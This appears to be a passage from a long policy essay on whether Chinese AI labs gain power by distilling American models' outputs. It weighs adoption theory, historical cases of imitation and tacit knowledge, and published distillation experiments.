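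American universities, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) among the leaders, then created the discipline of chemical engineering. While a dye chemist knows how to make a particular dye, a chemical engineer learns the operations used to make many products, such as crystallising a substance out of a solution, and how to carry them out on a factory scale. Graduates were therefore useful to companies that refined petroleum or preserved food as well as to dye makers. Much of the gain appeared outside the chemical industry and was not counted in export figures for chemicals.

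Germany's near-monopoly in dyes lasted until the First World War, so leaked inventions probably don't explain why Germany fell short. Its lead in dyes was too narrow to raise productivity across the economy. The example is weaker evidence of how much chemical engineering itself helped the United States, because the discipline was only a few decades old in 1914 and the country also had a larger home market and more natural resources than Germany.

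### Copying and adopting weapons

Armed forces have also invented things that others used better. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, gives the example of the aircraft carrier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The British navy invented it in 1918, but Britain had the best battleship fleet in the world, and its officers first thought of carriers as a way to launch planes to spot for the battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as floating airfields, which changed naval warfare.

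Horowitz explains such cases with what he calls adoption capacity. How quickly a military innovation spreads, and whom it helps, depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. The cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Reorganisation is hardest when an innovation changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens the standing of an elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Leading militaries often struggle with such changes because it is hard to persuade an organisation to change when it believes it is ahead.

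Horowitz thought that how easily AI spread would depend on who developed it and how much computing power it required. If the useful algorithms came from commercial companies, he expected armed forces around the world to acquire them quickly, leaving the inventor with little advantage. If the important uses came out of defence research, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power, the leaders would keep more of their advantage. Heim made a similar argument about chips seven years later. In a separate essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz judged that AI's broad usefulness would limit the advantage of moving first in most areas.

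Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that imitation has also become harder, at least for complex weapons. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighter jets, even though it had far better access to foreign technology through trade, investment and espionage. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they explain that stolen designs had not closed the gap because designs leave out technical details, may be out of date and may not show how to make a material or fit the parts together. Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learned it through experience and never wrote it down, and it is scattered among thousands of engineers and workers.

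Tiny mistakes can ruin a complex product. A jet engine can fail because a turbine blade contains impurities or its cooling holes are slightly the wrong size. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before 2019, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. Software has the same problem. In War on the Rocks, Andrea and Mauro Gilli cite 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as a relatively low rate. At that rate, a million-line program would have 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter's software is longer than that.

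This argument does not apply well to a model's answers. A factory with an engine drawing still has to build the engine, whereas a student model trains directly on examples of the finished behaviour, and once it works, its owner can copy the file at almost no cost. The Gillis' reasoning fits training know-how and chip manufacturing much better, because both depend on long experience with processes that an outsider cannot see in the result.

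Ding's claim that nobody can keep a basic technology to itself may not extend to the most complicated products, which can stay with the leader long after the general principles have spread. A country could understand electricity and computing and still be unable to build the best jet engine.

### People and organisations as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they discuss how society adapts rather than which country wins. Their essay, published in November, announces a new research organisation. It builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet the year before.

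The 2026 essay describes AI as a transformative general-purpose technology and expects its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But it argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove any obstacles that keep a capable model from changing society. Others identify these obstacles well but want to preserve existing professions and rules. Kapoor and his co-authors want to find out which obstacles people can remove.

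Supporters of this view use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so faster discovery alone does not bring faster cures. Faster cures also depend on whether testing can speed up, perhaps by running some tests on computers, and whether regulators make the changes this would require. A country with a slightly weaker model but a quicker system for testing drugs might therefore get new medicines to patients sooner.

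This reasoning might not hold if AI took over AI research, because capabilities could improve so fast that past experience would be a poor guide. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents.

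### What this implies for copied outputs

Distillation most directly affects model capability. On Ding's theory, then, the part of the American lead most exposed to copying does not decide long-run power. A Chinese company that trains on a million answers from an American model may get a better model, but thousands of other companies would still need engineers who know how to use it.

Ding based his theory on history, not on the dispute over distillation. But he said in 2024 that the United States was "overly focused on preventing cutting-edge innovations from leaking" to its rivals, and he would presumably say the same of a campaign to stop rivals from copying model outputs. His example was the export controls on AI chips. He and Heim both doubt that having the best single model is a lasting advantage, but Heim supports the controls because chips limit how much AI a country can run, while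 Ding sees them as a continuation of the old hope of monopolising innovation.

He would rather put the effort into people. He told Schneider that the United States should train more ordinary AI engineers, for instance at community colleges, and give small businesses and a wider range of universities better access to computing power. By his count, 159 American universities meet a low baseline for training such engineers, compared with 29 in China. The count is a rough guide because it omits how many students each university trains and how many people learn on the job.

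Efforts to stop leaks can also damage adoption. Ding warns against turning away Chinese students, because they add to the number of AI engineers in the United States.

However, copying can still do harm under his theory. In the late nineteenth century, the United States was itself a follower. Its students brought German chemistry home, and its industries then made wider use of it than Germany's did. If China is better than the United States at adopting AI, cheap copies of American models could help it to overtake in the same way. The reassuring conclusion therefore depends on a separate judgement that the United States is the better adopter. Ding believes it is, partly because he thinks China's party-led system is bad at spreading technology to small and medium-sized companies, but the history of dyes and sewing machines cannot show whether he is right.

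### Objections and replies

Ding's claim that adoption leads to power rests mostly on three historical cases. That is a small sample, and in each case countries rose or fell for many reasons at once. The book also contains a statistical study of a larger group of countries, but that study covers the link between training software engineers and the spread of computers, so it supports his separate claim that skills lead to adoption.

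*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a book roundtable in the journal Asia Policy, includes a challenge to one of those cases. David Kang, one of the reviewers, argued that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people than the United States. China has about four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Kang also blamed Japan's failure to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019.

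Ding answered that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level, and its total output reached 71 percent. He added that a huge population is not enough, because power depends on efficiency as well as size. His two figures are hard to reconcile. He says Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so with 85 percent of American output per person, its economy would have been about 43 percent as large. The figures probably rest on different ways of converting yen into dollars. If the lower total is the better one, Kang's point about population is stronger than Ding allows.

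Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note in the roundtable that a country with an early monopoly on a technology might also be more likely to spread it widely. They regard Japan as good evidence against this, since it led in several new industries but spread computers poorly. Germany is similar. Britain is weaker evidence because it was home to both Watt and the mechanics who used the machines, so only two of the three cases clearly separate the inventor from the best adopter.

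Several reviewers thought the theory worked better in hindsight. Drezner doubted that anyone can recognise a general-purpose technology before it has spread, and Wei and Solingen wanted to know in advance which kinds of training would succeed. Ding concedes that he does not specify the exact institutions. For recognising the technologies, he points to a method that counts how many classes of patent mention a new technology. Recognition is less of a problem for AI, which already has uses in a wide range of industries.

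Measuring adoption may be harder. Victor Seow, a historian of technology, asked who decides what counts as successful uptake. In the ECIPE interview, Ding himself dismisses hospitals in China that announce they have integrated DeepSeek's model only as a publicity stunt. A count of organisations that say they use AI would include those hospitals along with ones that had reorganised their work around it.

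Drezner also complained that the theory leaves out politics. If a shift in power begins decades before anyone can see it, few politicians will have a reason to act in time. Ding agrees that getting them to act is difficult, partly because the benefits of wide adoption go to many scattered groups, while support for a leading industry creates a few obvious winners. But even if this problem makes the theory less useful, the theory could still be true.

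AI may also spread much faster than electricity did, since it needs fewer new buildings and reaches most users through devices they already own. Ding accepts that the delay has shortened slightly over time, but he dates the present era of AI from 2012 and does not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it first. He cites 2015 research by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new technology now reaches the leading companies of different countries sooner than before, while the gap between those companies and the rest of their own economies has widened. Copied models could follow this pattern, reaching another country in weeks but taking years to reach ordinary businesses there.

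Ding's theory is about productivity across a whole economy over decades, but some uses of AI can matter without reaching ordinary businesses. A model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos Preview could be a serious threat in the hands of a single intelligence agency, even if nobody else in the country had adopted AI. Whether a student model can do what its teacher does matters a great deal for a threat like that.

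## How much model capability passes through outputs

In 2023, most student models only sounded like their teachers, so they would have been of little use to an intelligence agency looking for software flaws. By 2025, some could solve nearly as many hard mathematics problems as their teachers. Both sides of the debate now accept that capability passes through outputs, but they disagree about how much passes and how much of Chinese models' progress this explains.

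### Why early copies disappointed

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether cheap copies of ChatGPT were as capable as they seemed. They collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so they didn't need OpenAI's API. They then trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

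On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. Yet when about 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them, they judged roughly 70 percent of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the best student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

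Narrow copying worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples of factual questions and answers about Wikipedia topics, and a student model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. A larger starting model improved broad ability far more than extra answers did. They concluded that ChatGPT had gained most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that a set of answers perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data could not make up the difference.

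### What students learned from DeepSeek-R1

Since OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, reasoning models have written out long working before they answer, in which they try approaches, find mistakes and backtrack. A student model that learns to check its working can do so on problems it has never seen, whereas a memorised fact helps only where that fact is relevant.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports how well reasoning ability passes to a student model. The company collected about 800,000 example answers, including about 600,000 to reasoning problems. For the reasoning problems, it sampled several answers per question and kept only correct ones. It then trained smaller open-weight models on the examples with supervised fine-tuning and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows R1 and the four students built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

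| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

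AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American school pupils, and MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier contest problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. The largest student model scored within about 7 points of R1 on AIME and 9 points on GPQA Diamond. The difference in size between the two models is smaller than their total parameter counts suggest, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

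The smallest student learned a lot about contest mathematics but little about science. On AIME it beat two leading commercial models of 2024, GPT-4o (which scored 9.3 percent) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which scored 16 percent). It scored 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25 percent, and both commercial models scored far higher. It had learned a way of working through problems, but not the knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology that a larger model has.

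R1 was an unusually easy teacher to copy. DeepSeek owned it, so the company could train the student models on R1's full reasoning and sample as many answers as it wanted. OpenAI's customers do not normally see the full reasoning of its models. But DeepSeek's paper describes training the students on written examples alone, which a customer could do too. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, instead treats the case as distillation in the 2015 sense, with access to the teacher's token probabilities.

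### How many tokens it takes

DeepSeek's final set contained 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens from Claude. Dividing that by the 13 million exchanges Anthropic reported gives about 7,700 tokens per exchange:

100,000,000,000 / 13,000,000 ≈ 7,700

The result is lower than the 10,000 tokens per exchange that Epoch AI assumed, because Epoch AI rounded the number of exchanges down to 10 million. All 13 million exchanges would total 130 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, or 325 billion at 25,000 each, the top of the range that Interconnects uses. The lowest of these estimates is more than twenty times the size of the R1 set.

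MiniMax therefore probably had enough material to teach a student model a great deal, even after discarding much of it. But nobody outside the company knows how much it used for training. Interconnects points out that developers often use another company's model to clean up data they already have, generating many tokens to get a few good ones. If the exchanges were steps in long programming sessions, many of them may also have repeated earlier text.

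The volume of outputs can be a misleading guide to how much capability they transfer, as DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude show. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, its 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, not far short of the set used to train the R1 students. Yet Interconnects expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and thought a small team had probably collected them for experiments. The R1 students had little prior training in long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model when it queried Claude, so it had less to learn from each token.

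### What reinforcement learning adds

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, thinks the role of copied answers is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he describes a long process that starts with fine-tuning a model on perhaps a million copied examples. The laboratory then trains the model on the best of the model's own answers, and finally puts it through extensive reinforcement learning. As laboratories have expanded this last stage, the copied examples have contributed a smaller share of the finished model's performance.

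Lambert also doubts that Chinese companies gain much by using the strongest American models as graders during reinforcement learning, because grading is unreliable and those models are too expensive to use at that scale. He thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared too late to have influenced Kimi K3 significantly, although the US agencies listed it among Moonshot's teacher models. Lambert and the agencies could both be right if Moonshot used Fable 5 only late and in a minor way.

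Beren Millidge (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that losing access to American models would not greatly slow Chinese laboratories. In Millidge's view, the large jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a model has to learn from its own attempts. A laboratory with no copied examples could sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and train on those, though this would use more computing power. Zyphra distils other companies' models, so Millidge has practical experience of the method and an interest in its reputation.

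DeepSeek's experiments are the best support for this argument. Before R1, the company trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers and for following a required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, almost as high as R1's, and it scored slightly higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond. But it mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was poor at general requests. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's outputs, cleaned up by another DeepSeek model, to make the starting examples for R1.

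R1-Zero's starting model may have been trained on web text that included reasoning by OpenAI's o1. To check whether this explained the result, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, a month before o1's release. It scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce some reasoning skill without copied reasoning, although this small model remained far behind R1.

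Smaller models gained much more from copying than from reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* compares two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One was trained only with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps, and scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 percent on GPQA Diamond. The other was trained only on R1's answers and scored 72.6 and 62.1 percent. Because both versions began from the same model, the difference comes close to measuring what the answers contribute.

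The leading Chinese laboratories build models with many times more than 32 billion parameters, so R1-Zero is probably the better guide to their position. It is an imperfect guide because DeepSeek did not report training a model of R1's size on an American model's answers first. Such a model might have surpassed R1 or reached the same level sooner.

A student model trained on a teacher's outputs can surpass the teacher with later training. Interconnects describes a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

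### The value of a start in a new field

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt and makes n independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

DeepSeek had its models make 16 attempts at each question and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. When all 16 fail, they get the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success on only 1.6 percent of questions. If copied examples raise its success rate to one in twenty, that share rises to 56 percent, so the model can learn from about 35 times as many questions.

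*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which small models were to be trained to plan trips and handle customers' requests to an online shop. One of them, a version of Meta's Llama already trained on R1's outputs, completed none of the tasks in either test, so reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to reinforce. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, followed by reinforcement learning, it completed 12 percent of the trip-planning tasks and 16 percent of the shop tasks.

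Lambert accepts that copied answers can be very useful when a model enters a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. Millidge replies that laboratories usually find it harder to build varied tasks and graders that a model cannot trick than to get the first successes.

Millidge is probably right about school mathematics and ordinary programming, where any serious laboratory already has a model that succeeds fairly often. But the American lead consists largely of tasks that Chinese models cannot yet do well, and a few thousand good examples of those tasks could save a lot of searching. Copied answers might therefore help a laboratory follow the leader into a new field sooner, even if they account for only a small part of what the finished model can do.

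### Learning from actions when the reasoning is hidden

Lambert thinks that hiding a model's reasoning gives real protection against copying, because answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. He believes distillers get around the API's restrictions to obtain it. For agentic tasks, Penaloza's team found that a record of the teacher model's actions may be enough to train another model, even without the reasoning.

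Their method uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a record of a stronger agent's actions, such as its tool calls, while the student is given only the task. Training rewards successful attempts and keeps the model's behaviour in the two roles similar, so the model gradually learns to do the task without the record. The records came from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose reasoning is open, so the researchers could also test ordinary training with the full reasoning included. The results below show the percentage of tasks that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B completed.

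| Training | Trip planning | Online shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| New method, actions only (best version for each test) | 44.1% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 itself | 45.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |

The students learned more from actions alone than other students learned from the full reasoning by the standard route. How much of the teacher's advantage they gained depended heavily on the task. One way to measure this is the share of the original gap that a student closed:

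share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

The share was 96 percent on trip planning, 58 percent on the shop tasks and 17 percent on the airline tasks, which the shop-trained model had never practised. The airline results varied a lot between runs. Some of these gains came from reinforcement learning. The new method added about 17 points over reinforcement learning alone on trip planning, 7 on the shop tasks and 5 on the airline tasks.

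The teacher completed 45 percent of trip-planning tasks, which is below the frontier of late 2026, and a better teacher might be harder to match. Visible reasoning also still helped the smaller student, Qwen3-4B, which did best with it on a set of search tasks outside its training. But a large Chinese laboratory has stronger students than either of the two tested, so hiding the reasoning may protect an agent's skills less than the companies hope.

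*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found a similar difference between mathematics and code. Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter student on a larger model's answers to 10,000 prompts, after changing the answers in ways a seller might use to stop copying. Removing the working and leaving only the final answer lowered the student's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent but did not hurt its coding. Unlike a bare numerical answer, a finished program shows most of the steps that solve the problem. Rewording the answers or replacing 30 percent of them with deliberately wrong ones gave almost no protection.

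Jiang's test may exaggerate the harm to the student's mathematics performance. The same procedure reduced the teacher's score from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. That score should not have fallen if the procedure had removed only the working and kept every final answer, so some of the student's training examples probably lacked a usable answer too. The coding result matters more here, because Anthropic says Alibaba and MiniMax mainly sought programming and agent skills.

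This kind of training can raise a student's score without passing on knowledge from the teacher. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution. They gave the copy solutions to unrelated problems and trained the model to move away from the copy's predictions. Qwen3-8B's AIME score still rose from about 26 to 71.5 percent, as its answers became much longer. Apparently the model could already solve many of these problems but had been stopping too soon.

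This experiment had no stronger teacher, and the researchers ran the models with their built-in thinking mode switched off, so the models had an unusual amount of unused ability to bring out. But bringing out unused ability may also explain part of the gains from ordinary distillation. A rival could get that part without the leader's answers, once it knew that longer thinking helped.

### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

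Experiments suggest that students often don't learn most from the strongest teacher available, so followers may not need the latest American models. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose examples for a reasoning student. In each they trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored clearly higher on several of the tests. When the training examples were mathematics questions, QwQ-32B's students averaged 71.6 percent on mathematics tests and R1's averaged 64.8 percent. A third teacher, a reasoning model from Microsoft, produced much worse students than either.

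The reason may be that a small student can follow a smaller model's reasoning more easily. How the teacher answers also matters. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), students gained more from teachers that wrote out their reasoning than from larger teachers that did not, even when the reasoning teachers were less accurate.

The two best teachers in the OpenThoughts comparison were open-weight Chinese models. Chinese laboratories therefore have good domestic teachers for common reasoning skills, and blocking American APIs would not take those away. A block would matter more for skills that only the newest American models have. But the students in the comparison were all small, and a student close to the frontier may need a teacher that can do things it can't.

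### Practised tests and new ones

Style fooled the Berkeley study's crowd workers, and benchmark scores can also mislead if the training closely resembles the test. To guard against this, Guha and colleagues set aside four tests until they had chosen their methods. They trained their final model, OpenThinker3-7B, on 1.2 million examples generated by QwQ-32B.

| Test kept aside | Before training | After training |
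|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| HMMT, a harder mathematics contest | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| Newer LiveCodeBench problems | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple-choice questions) | 12.7% | 10.2% |

The student had learned more than the answers to particular problems, since it did well on contests it had not trained for. But it made no progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, where guessing could explain its scores both before and after training. Its new skill carried over to similar problems but not to expert knowledge in general. In Penaloza's study, which covered more practical work, a student that had improved greatly at serving a shop's customers likewise learned little about booking flights.

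Voters in head-to-head comparisons preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's smaller distilled model, only about 56 percent of the time. Yet Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge, and warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. Interconnects adds that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look slightly closer to the American ones than they are, because good scores attract attention in a crowded market. If so, public scores understate the American lead and overstate how much capability has been copied through outputs.

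### What narrowed the gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into one number. On this index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in 2023. The gap was 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points that November. In 2026 the best American model scored 163 and the best Chinese one 158, a gap of 5 points.

Chinese models have caught up a long way since 2023, but it is impossible to tell from the index how much distillation contributed, because nobody can observe how large the gap would be without it. Copying has achieved very little if that gap would now be 6 points, but a great deal if it would be 20.

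The timing raises some doubt that distillation was the main reason the gap narrowed. The US agencies date the copying campaigns from at least late 2024, and by January 2025 the gap had already fallen from 26 points to 3. It then tripled by November, even though the agencies say the copying continued. But Chinese developers may well have trained on American outputs earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown even more in 2025 without distillation. The January gap was also small partly because the comparison came just after a strong Chinese release, DeepSeek's R1.

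Other causes could have produced the same pattern. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the gap in capability has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has too. It also notes that several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, when getting reasoning to work brought unusually large gains. Some may have learned from o1's answers, but R1-Zero shows that a laboratory could achieve most of the gain in mathematics with its own reinforcement learning. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI (Z.AI), has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

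The American official who told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the lead had narrowed may have seen intelligence on what Chinese companies did with the answers. The two people who disputed this know Chinese developers' operations, though they may have reasons to play down copying's role. The published experiments fit their account better. Copying greatly improved DeepSeek's small student models, but a model the size of R1 reached a similar level in mathematics without it. Interconnects also doubts that distillation is crucial to how well Chinese laboratories refine their models, and expects its effect on the time lag to be hard to measure.

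But distillation could still be important in fields where American models have only just moved ahead. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had distilled o1, warned that relying too much on the method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies' breakthroughs, according to AsiaOne. A laboratory that relied on it this heavily could stay close behind for years and still have trouble taking the lead.

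## Whether training know-how, talent and data pass with the answers

A rival laboratory that trains on a leading model's answers may get a model that can do most of what the leader's model could do a few months earlier. To build its next model without copying, the rival needs people who know how to train a frontier model, and suitable training data. It learns very little about training from the answers and gains no skilled staff. It does get useful data, but the kinds that are now hardest to obtain mostly stay with the leader.

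### Why lasers built from articles failed

Engineers can write down part of what they know about training. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, call knowledge explicit if it consists of "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". A training recipe may fit into a few sentences, as Toner told the Senate, and anyone who reads them has it. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can't fully put into words. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Spinardi and MacKenzie compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which nobody teaches children with a long list of instructions.

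Tacit knowledge matters even for fairly simple machines. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of a new gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built a basic version could build another in a few days. The Canadians published papers and received visitors from all over the world. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one.

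In Physics Today's *Q&A* interview, Collins says one cause of the failures was that a circuit diagram doesn't show how long the wires should be. People who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the long lead from there to the top electrode stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode.

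Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary, whereas experienced builders know which details don't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A team that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. Another team filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

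A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it, but never enough" for anyone else to do it. Much the same is true of a model's answers. They prove that somebody has trained a model to do a certain job, which may be valuable to know, but they don't show how.

### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial in a much larger project, the design of nuclear weapons. The version of their study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories and on the history of other countries' bombs.

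The Soviet Union had about the best explicit knowledge a follower could hope for. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the first American atomic bomb. Stalin gave the work enormous priority, and the Soviet designers decided to copy the bomb. It took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design, said his people had to do all the same calculations and experiments. But the documents gave them the confidence to try fewer approaches in parallel.

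Besides diagrams, Britain had over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom later compiled a working manual from memory. Britain still took five years to build a bomb, and ended up with a different design. In 1944 planners had expected an atomic energy establishment, reactors included, to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 it had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

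These times probably overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. Both countries also had to build a plutonium industry. The Soviet Union did so in an economy that the war had devastated, and British officials with other priorities were slow to release skilled staff. The first foreign tests also all seem to have succeeded. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), reasonably concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, but is unlikely to stop.

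Designing a bomb on paper is easier than building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists new to nuclear weapons had to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The later weapons programs that MacKenzie and Spinardi studied had the most trouble with practical engineering. In Britain, for example, the explosive charges shrank unevenly in their casts.

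The American designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said it took about five years to become useful at their work and perhaps ten to master it. One had tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the designers had a reason to exaggerate, because some were resisting a ban on the nuclear tests that kept their profession going. But the Soviet and British histories, which don't depend on what the designers said, support their account.

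### What the answers reveal about training

A rival can learn even less about how to make a model from its answers than the Soviet Union learned about how to make the bomb from Fuchs's diagram. The answers don't show how the engineers mixed the training data, in what order they ran the stages of training or which attempts failed. A careful customer can guess some of this. For instance, other laboratories could see from o1's long pauses before answering that longer reasoning was worth trying.

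Distillation transfers almost no training know-how. It copies the skills that a laboratory's innovations produced, so Anthropic is imprecise when it writes that Chinese laboratories use distillation to "harvest the innovations" in American models. If a company trains its model on Claude's programming sessions, the model may become better at programming, but the company's engineers don't learn how Anthropic taught Claude to program.

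Copied answers can substitute for some training know-how, because a laboratory that can copy a skill doesn't immediately need a method for producing it. When the leader releases a model with a new skill, the follower has to copy again or find the method itself.

Copying well also takes know-how. Lambert says the OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 teams found it very hard to change their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. For the reinforcement learning that follows, Millidge lists problems that each laboratory has to solve for itself. Even a large number of good answers from Claude would leave two of them unsolved. Automatic graders sometimes mark good work as bad, and when thousands of attempts run at once, some come from a slightly older version of the model than the one the engineers are updating, which distorts the training.

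Tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit forever. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but later anyone could buy a machine that did the job. Similarly, OpenAI kept its method for the reasoning model o1 secret, but four months later DeepSeek published its own in a paper. A good deal of know-how has become public this way, without anyone having to extract it from a model.

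### Gossip, staff moves and reimplementation

Economists call it a spillover when one company's research benefits others that didn't pay for it. Epoch AI names three ways this happens between AI laboratories: researchers gossip, change jobs, and rebuild other people's inventions from public information. Rebuilding often starts with what Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that other athletes soon matched once one runner had shown it was possible.

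A small academic team knew the broad outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but not its exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months the team had built its own program, RoseTTAFold, which came out on the same day that DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. On a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent.

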